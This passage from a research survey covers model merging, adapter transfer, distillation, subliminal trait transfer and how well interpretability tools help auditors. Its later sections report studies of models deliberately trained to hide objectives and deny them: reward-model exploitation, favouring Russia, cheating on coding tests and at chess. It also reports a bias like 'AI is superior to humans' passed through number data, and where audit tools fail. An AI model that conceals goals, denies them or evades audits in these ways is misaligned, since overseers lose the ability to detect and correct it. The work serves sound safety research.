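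Merging works less well when nobody has chosen the models to fit together. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six merging methods on 16 benchmarks, using four open models and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. Only plain addition of task vectors reliably improved on both the base model and the best individual version, and the gain was generally below 1%. TIES-Merging performed about the same as the base model, perhaps partly because Hitit and colleagues averaged its changes and then multiplied them by 0.1, whereas they added task vectors at full strength.

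### Matching the neurons of separately trained networks

Networks trained from different starting points normally have a high loss barrier between them, even if they do the same thing. Suppose a network computes |x| with two hidden neurons. The neurons receive x and −x and set negative values to zero, and the output is their sum. The incoming weights are (1, −1) and the outgoing weights are (1, 1). A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its incoming weights are (−1, 1). Averaging the two networks' weights gives incoming weights of (0, 0), so the output is 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's neurons before averaging makes the two networks identical, so their average also outputs |x|.

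In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced three algorithms that look for such a reordering of neurons in real networks. They joined two independently trained ResNet image classifiers with no barrier, which they believed nobody had done before. They argued that training often leads to nearly the same region of low loss once differences in neuron order are removed. But they also gave a counterexample showing that this is not always true, and found that success depends on how wide the networks are and how long they are trained.

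Merging more than two networks is harder. Ainsworth and colleagues' procedure repeatedly matches one network to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network, because the networks in it are not yet aligned. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

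Language models are harder to align because their residual streams can also differ by a rotation. Even with a good alignment, merging can only combine neurons that have counterparts in the other model. Sweeney found few stable one-to-one matches between neurons in separately pretrained language models of different generations.

### Moving fine-tuning to a new base

Developers regularly replace their base models, and would like to keep the fine-tuning they did on the old ones. Much of it takes the form of LoRA adapters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer uses

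W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α sets the size of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 0.4% as many numbers as the matrix.

An adapter's weights are expressed in the coordinates of its base model, so the same adapter can have a different effect on another model. This can happen even when the models differ only by a rotation, as models A and B from the first section do. Model A's output is 3s + f, where s is sentiment and f is formality, and an adapter that adds (1, 0) to its weights changes this to 4s + f. Model B has the same original output, but its activation is (−f, s) and its weights are (−1, 3). The same adapter changes those weights to (0, 3) and the output to 3s, which removes the influence of formality and leaves that of sentiment unchanged. An adapter for B would have to add (0, 1) to produce 4s + f.

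*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) applies neuron matching to this problem. It reorders a task vector to fit a newly pretrained model of the same design, then adds it to that model. In one set of tests, the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* raised the new model's scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

Other methods transfer adapters between models. *LoRA-X* (2025) trains adapters that only strengthen or weaken directions already present in the base model's weights. An adapter for an image style carried over from one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to another, while an ordinary adapter moved in the same way did not reproduce the style. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) also converts the part of an adapter that lies outside those directions. Both methods depend on strong correlations between corresponding layers,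 which related versions of a model are more likely to have. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) attempts to transfer adapters between different language models by aligning the main directions of their weight matrices, without using training data.

A transferred adapter could outperform the new base model alone and still have lost most of its effect, so a fairer test compares it with a model retrained on the task. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) includes this comparison when it moves task vectors from a T5 language model with 3 billion parameters to a smaller one. Where the original data are still available, *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) suggests a compromise between transfer and retraining, which is to start the retraining from the old fine-tuned weights.

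### Distillation

Distillation needs no correspondence between weights. A student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, so the two can have entirely different designs. If p_k is the probability that the teacher gives to token k at some position and q_k is the student's, training minimises the average over positions of

L = −Σ p_k log q_k,

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.25 and "car" 0.05. A student that trains only on text sampled from the teacher gets one of these words at a time. A student that trains on the probabilities learns in a single step that "dog" is a much better answer than "car". This second kind of training, often called logit distillation, requires access to the teacher's probabilities and tokens that both models share.

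The student learns the teacher's behaviour, but Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample implies that it may not learn the teacher's internal organisation, so a probe made for the teacher may not work on the student.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on more than the training data seem to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student model was not given the prompt about owls, but it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not, for example, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student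 was a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start at weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step Δ_T that reduces its loss on some trait. Let J be the table of how much each output on the unrelated data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, that step is

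Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the data are about. To a first approximation, its loss on the trait also falls if the teacher's step changed the outputs at all.

For example, suppose each model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), Δ_T = (0.2, 0.1) and η = 0.1. The teacher's output rises by 0.4, and the student's step is 0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.04, 0.08). Its dot product with Δ_T is 0.016, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. A student that started from different weights might have J = (1, −3). For the same gap of 0.4, it would move by (0.04, −0.12), whose dot product with Δ_T is −0.004. In that network, the direction (0.2, 0.1) may also have nothing to do with the trait.

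The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, where chance is 10%. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

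How much passes from teacher to student also depends on how much information the outputs carry. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show mathematically that having too few spare outputs limits the transfer. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's ordinary outputs for digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. In two convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion passed to the student.

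### What the number sequences carry

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple mechanism for subliminal learning in language models. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar one. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of the behaviour. Transfer between models is probably difficult because a direction's effect on random-looking numbers is largely specific to one model, so another model cannot easily recover the direction from them.

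In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's prompt with a steering vector trained to produce a chosen statement. This made transfer stronger and extended it from single words to whole sentences, such as "AI is superior to humans", in four models. The students still gave these sentences a low probability, though clearly higher than before. Morgulis and Hewitt then froze the original model and trained a new vector to predict the teacher's numbers. The new vector was very similar to the one that had steered the teacher, and when it was added to the original model, that model wrote text from which another model could describe the hidden bias. An auditor with such a dataset and the right base model might detect the bias before anyone trains on the data.

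Researchers disagreed for some months about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the first result to the learning rate, which needs separate tuning at each rank. When they tuned it this way, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Both figures come from the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so they don't show the typical size of the effect.

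However, transfer can still occur when all the weights are trained. It occurred with much more data, and Morgulis and Hewitt produced it with steered teachers and only 10,000 examples. Feng and colleagues also found that penalizing large weight changes strengthened the effect. A developer who tries to keep out unwanted traits by limiting how far a student can move from its base may therefore let in more of them.

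A shared starting point is also less necessary than it seemed. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that the teacher in effect acts as a random network when it produces the numbers, so only a student with the same initial weights could pick up the trait from them. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. They compared students of teachers biased towards an animal with control students of unbiased teachers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

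| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurs but is weak, and the medians exclude the many students that acquired nothing measurable. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an effect only for models with a shared starting point. Part of the signal may also be simpler than a model-specific code. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

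In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits more complex than a harmless preference for an animal between copies of Qwen models. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat. A third teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. Its student learned part of the function from unrelated text when trained on the teacher's probabilities, but learned only the format of the answers, not their values, when trained on sampled text alone.

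### Distillation as a way to expose hidden behaviour

If hidden traits pass to students so readily, an auditor might learn about a suspect model by training a student on its outputs and questioning the student. Prasanna, Tay and Westover tested this in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026). The student may learn the suspect model's bad goal more readily than the model's habit of hiding it, so questioning the student could reveal the goal. If the student does not learn the goal, the developer may still get a more capable student that is safe to use.

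They used 14 models from AuditBench, each a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. One, for example, subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Each model answered ordinary chat requests, and the original Llama model learned to match its 20 most likely tokens at each position. The loss treats all other tokens as one extra category:

L = −Σ p_k log q_k − (1 − Σ p_k) log(1 − Σ q_k),

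where the sums run over those 20 tokens. The researchers then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other AI assistants, under three sets of instructions. The table gives the average share of answers that revealed the hidden behaviour.

| Instructions | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional name and developer only | 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7% | 40% |
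| Told not to deny having a goal | 22% | 65% |

The students' figures come from whichever point in training gave the most admissions. This favours the students, but the researchers report that the result does not depend on it. For some behaviours, admissions rose and later fell, as if the student had learned the behaviour first and the denial afterwards. Removing explicit examples from the training data made no significant difference, so they were not the main cause. One behaviour, growing more excitable over a conversation, cannot appear in a single answer, but its student described it in over 80% of answers under the most direct instructions.

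Admissions help only if an auditor can recognise them without knowing what to look for. Under those same instructions, another language model acting as auditor identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour from three answers in 78% of trials with students and 38% with teachers. With 20 answers, the figures were 87% and 80%. With 50, the auditor described the behaviour exactly more often for teachers (62%) than for students (49%), so students tend to reveal the topic more reliably than the details. False alarms are a serious problem. Given 50 answers from a student whose teacher had nothing to hide, the auditor correctly found no hidden behaviour in only 18% of trials. When pressed to name a goal, such students often invent one, typically that of keeping users engaged.

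The method also depends heavily on the student and teacher sharing a base model. Students built on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B revealed the behaviour in 18% of answers, less often than the teachers did. Prasanna and colleagues had first hoped to use an unrelated, weaker model as the student, but now suggest using a version of the suspect model from before its reinforcement learning. Outside auditors would need the developer to supply that version, and if the model is very capable, the earlier version might already be able to deceive them.

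Students also revealed little (7%) when the teachers had learned their denials through a different training method, perhaps because those teachers represented their own behaviour less clearly. In the main experiment, students revealed most about the behaviours that a natural language autoencoder could read from the teacher's activations, so distillation may add little for an auditor who has one. The method is meant for models that recognise audits and behave well on purpose, but none of the 14 models does this.

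Prasanna and colleagues tried to transfer a skill without an unwanted trait by distilling mathematical ability into a Llama student from a Qwen model prompted to love a certain animal. The student's mathematics improved, but it also named that animal as its favourite 34% of the time. Training for 16 rounds on 1,000 examples, instead of once on 16,000, cut this to 2% and kept the gain in mathematics. The drop is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that transfer grows with the number of distinct examples. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal, then removing the instruction, also worked, but only when the instruction named the animal precisely, so a developer who does not know what is wrong with a teacher could not use this method.

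## Tests of whether internal tools help auditors

Auditors who look for hidden goals in a model usually cannot check their conclusions, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. In an auditing game, one group trains the model, and investigators try to find the behaviour without knowing how the model was trained. Researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing the success of investigators who have it with that of investigators who don't. A tool can describe a model's activations correctly and still not help, if the investigators could have learned the same thing by talking to the model.

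### The first auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game by Samuel Marks and colleagues that much later work builds on. Chat models learn partly from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement and scores their answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have in common only that they should earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to reveal this objective.

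Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to the training data traced its odd behaviour to errors in reward models and identified the 52 errors, but the fourth team, which didn't have the data, failed. The three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the data that described the errors.

The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features, and found the crucial training data after 90 minutes. The researchers later found the documents just as easily without the SAE, by searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same prompt. The team's success is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that an SAE can extract information hidden in a model.

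The SAE had a clearer advantage when auditors started from the model's behaviour. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the data with that recipe returned only more recipes, but some of the features active during the answer were related to reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they contributed to the choice of chocolate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

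### Automated auditors

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an AI agent repeatedly to measure its success rate. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

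Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search those documents. Such a search would not help an auditor who lacks the training data, or whose model developed a bad goal without any documents describing it.

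They therefore repeated the game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), both trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, and found references to known biases of reward models. These rates can't be compared with the earlier 13% because the agents were different.

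The SAE trained on generic text had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. This is probably because generic text rarely called up the model's knowledge of the invented errors. The NLA's training text also lacked the documents, but its verbalizer, as a copy of the model organism, may have drawn on its own knowledge of them. If so, its descriptions would still help an auditor find the objective, but they would be poor evidence of what the model was representing while it wrote the recipe.

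Other details of the test favoured the NLA. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules gave it too little. They adjusted the new rules until the automatic grader agreed with their judgements of 22 reports, then used those rules for every run.

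Agents with only the pretraining data did well without an NLA because they found the invented documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". When agents had the data from all stages of training, they tended to search the later stages, which did not contain the documents, and an NLA improved their success. NLAs mainly helped agents recognise the common cause of the odd behaviours, and did not significantly increase the number of these behaviours that agents found.

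### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A result on one model organism may depend on how its developers trained it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the training of the 56 models used as a test in earlier sections. Each of the 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or praising only researchers from Anthropic, comes in four versions. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model had weaker training against confessing and the other had stronger training, which also penalised examples of confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confessing and about 2% after the stronger version.

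An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. All the sets allowed ordinary chat, and 12 added one more tool. Several of these tools need no access to the model's internals:

- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer.
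- Text completion makes it continue a text outside the chat format.

Sheshadri and colleagues also made "scaffolded" versions of these three, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
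| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that used the model's internals were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models were trained on documents, but hardly changed it if they were trained on conversations. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points below ordinary chat on the document-trained models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training, no tool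 of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

The prompting tools had some practical advantages. An agent could give a scaffolded tool a hint about what to explore and receive a hundred new answers. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, so the agent could not use them to examine a suspicious answer. The experiment also tested one added tool at a time, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes agents that combine tools, for instance by turning a probe into a steering vector to check whether the model uses the direction the probe reads.

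### Evidence that an agent fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent, by giving the tools' outputs to a language model and asking it whether they revealed the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents used good tools too little. They never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed behaviours that agents with just the plain version found in only about 15% of runs. Noisy tools also distracted agents from better ideas. A model steered towards honesty often reported faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own as agents with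 chat alone.

Agents also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the known tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's conversation summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

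An internal tool can help when its output suggests a subject that the agent would not otherwise have raised. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with scaffolded text completion and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. For the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling revealed the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs, because the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

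### Models that do not explain themselves

Since prompting works so well on some model organisms, an internal tool may appear useful only because it was compared with weak prompting. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and built an experiment to avoid it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the copies were also trained to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a confident explanation based on unrelated facts, and a third were not trained to explain.

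An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its other decisions. Let D be those ten examples, V any explanation from the model, W the output of an internal tool, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The mutual information I measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has everything else. If I is 0.02 in natural units (about 0.03 bits), the tool can improve the best prediction by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If a correct explanation already determines the decision, I is zero and even a perfect tool cannot improve the best prediction. Real agents don't predict perfectly, so extra information can also make their predictions worse.

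The table gives the accuracy of the agents' predictions, averaged over rules of all lengths. The margins of error are about 2 points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
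| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. In the other two groups, only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, clearly helped. A gradient measures how much the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if a fact in the input changed slightly, so it indicates which facts affect the decision. The other tools mostly revealed which facts were in the input, which the agent could already see. For the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether that fact belonged to the hidden rule explained another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and another 56%.

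Even the best tool, relevance patching, helped only partly. It identified the relevant facts well, but the agents still had to work out the exact thresholds from ten examples. On rules with four facts, every agent was right only about 57% to 61% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try 78 ways to improve the method over about 25 hours, which added only 1 or 2 points of accuracy.

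They argue that the simple rules and clearly labelled facts make Pando easier than a real audit, so tools that fail on it are unlikely to succeed elsewhere. This may not hold for the logit lens, whose poor result in Pando may be partly due to how the models were trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged the Pando models, which scored 14% below the original Gemma model in a test of chat quality. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The models that recovered most of their general ability tended to be those whose rules became easier to find with the logit lens.

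### Behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether internal tools help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE, finds examples in four steps:

1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers.
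3. An AI agent changes the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each change.
4. A separate judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. The input names evidently caused the mistake, because it occurred in only one of 30 answers after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing what the code did.

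Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. Another language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would substantially alter how often the behaviour occurred. The right answers came from experiments, so they did not depend on anyone's explanation being correct. Some predictors could also make five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 proposed changes to Gemma's prompts.

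| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also failed to help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Neither allowing more requests nor having an AI agent search overnight for better prompts and settings changed the result.

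The predictors did use the tools, which sometimes helped. For instance, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned whether a model could generate text, so the predictor correctly doubted that a reminder about answering in natural language would change the recommendation. In another case, Gemma was asked about streamers on Twitch, a video site, and chose the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly expected that changing the default would make no difference.

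The NLA's output stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. It often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a reader could usually see both in the conversation. Similarly, most tools in Pando revealed what was in the input but not what affected the decision. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, and they excluded steering and other interventions because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor must guess. They also don't know how much better a predictor could have done, since the effects of some changes may be impossible to predict without making them.

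### What this means for real audits

Anthropic uses such tools in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues say their result neither refutes nor validates this use. They could test only behaviours whose causes they could check by changing the prompt, but auditors most need internal tools when no such check is possible. Most of the behaviours they tested were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. A more complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation inside the model.

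Auditors also often ask what a model believed, which is a different question from what would change its behaviour. An NLA might correctly indicate that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. But this is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it thought the bypass illegitimate, which is again a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence and testing them with experiments where possible. They also recommend separating what a tool reveals from what a reader could learn from the conversation. Most case studies in system cards lack this comparison.

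Defenders of internal tools often say the tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which auditors can then test by other means. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA paper to older Claude models, without giving the causes that the NLA had helped to find. One was Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer English messages in Russian. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. Auditors also cannot tell from the guesses alone which of several plausible causes is right.

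A model can also be trained to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of CHIVE experiments, and these models then did about as well on the prediction test as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well, so there was no evidence that the original models used special knowledge of their own internal states.

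### Whether planted behaviour is easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their tools did better in earlier games because planted behaviour stands out. A model trained to hide a secret word may represent that word even in unrelated conversations, so an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the text. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the text, so it does not stand out.

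How well tools detect a planted behaviour can also depend on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each habit appeared about equally often in nearly all its versions. In most cases, tools such as activation oracles, steering and the logit lens still did much better on some versions than on others. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. The hardest to read were often models that learned the habit during a normal stage of chat training instead of afterwards, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a habit.

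Distillation made the habits even harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues trained new "student" models on conversations written by the original "teacher" models, using a different base model to avoid subliminal learning. The tools usually detected much less in the students, even though the researchers had tried to match how often each student and its teacher showed the habit. A tool's success rate on model organisms therefore depends partly on how developers made those models. All these models had only about a billion parameters, so the differences might be smaller or larger in the models auditors most need to examine.

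More realistic models are not always harder to read, however. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and chat ability (0.61). A realistic test therefore needs models without obvious traces of training or unnecessary damage to their abilities. Wang and colleagues suggest scaling down a trained model's task vector, which moves the model part of the way back towards its base. This restores some of its original abilities but may weaken the planted behaviour.

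AuditBench and CHIVE set different tasks, so the difference in their results does not by itself show that natural behaviour is harder to find. In AuditBench, the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas in CHIVE the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. A tool that draws attention to an unexpected subject could help with discovery but be useless for judging causes. A fair comparison would set the same task for planted and natural behaviour, with the same tools and equally good prompting. It would also need to include uncooperative models, because a model or developer that works against these tools can make their readings misleading.

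## Access, law and evidence in real audits

The investigators in these tests had whatever tools the researchers wanted to compare. In a real audit, the developer largely decides what an outside auditor may examine, and this access determines which methods the auditor can use. It also affects how much the auditor can prove with a reading from inside a model, because checking the reading often requires further access.

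### What each level of access permits

The table lists six things a developer can open to an auditor, the methods each one makes possible, and what the auditor still cannot conclude.

| Access | Methods it adds | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Prompting, repeated sampling, reading any written reasoning, training a student on the answers | What the model represents but does not write |
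| Token probabilities | Ranking candidate answers, distillation on probabilities, amplifying differences from a reference model | Facts that the activations encode but the probabilities rank wrongly |
| Activations | Probes, sparse dictionaries, activation oracles, natural language autoencoders, steering | Knowledge that no tested input calls up |
| Weights | Gradients, weight decomposition, editing, fine-tuning tests | Which parts of the weights a later stage of training changed |
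| Base model | Subtracting its weights or activations from those of the tuned model | Behaviour that the base model already had |
| Training data | Searching for the documents that taught a behaviour | Whether the model learned what the documents teach |

An auditor doesn't have to acquire these kinds of access in order. Someone who has only token probabilities can still benefit from the base model, because amplifying the differences between two models doesn't require their weights. Training data can matter more than internal access, as it did in Anthropic's first auditing game.

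An auditor with access to a model's activations may be allowed only to read them, or also to change them. Reading them is enough to show that a property can be decoded, but testing whether the model uses that property requires changing them. A developer can allow both without handing over the weights, by running the auditor's code on its own machines. The auditor must then trust that the activations come from the model that users will get.

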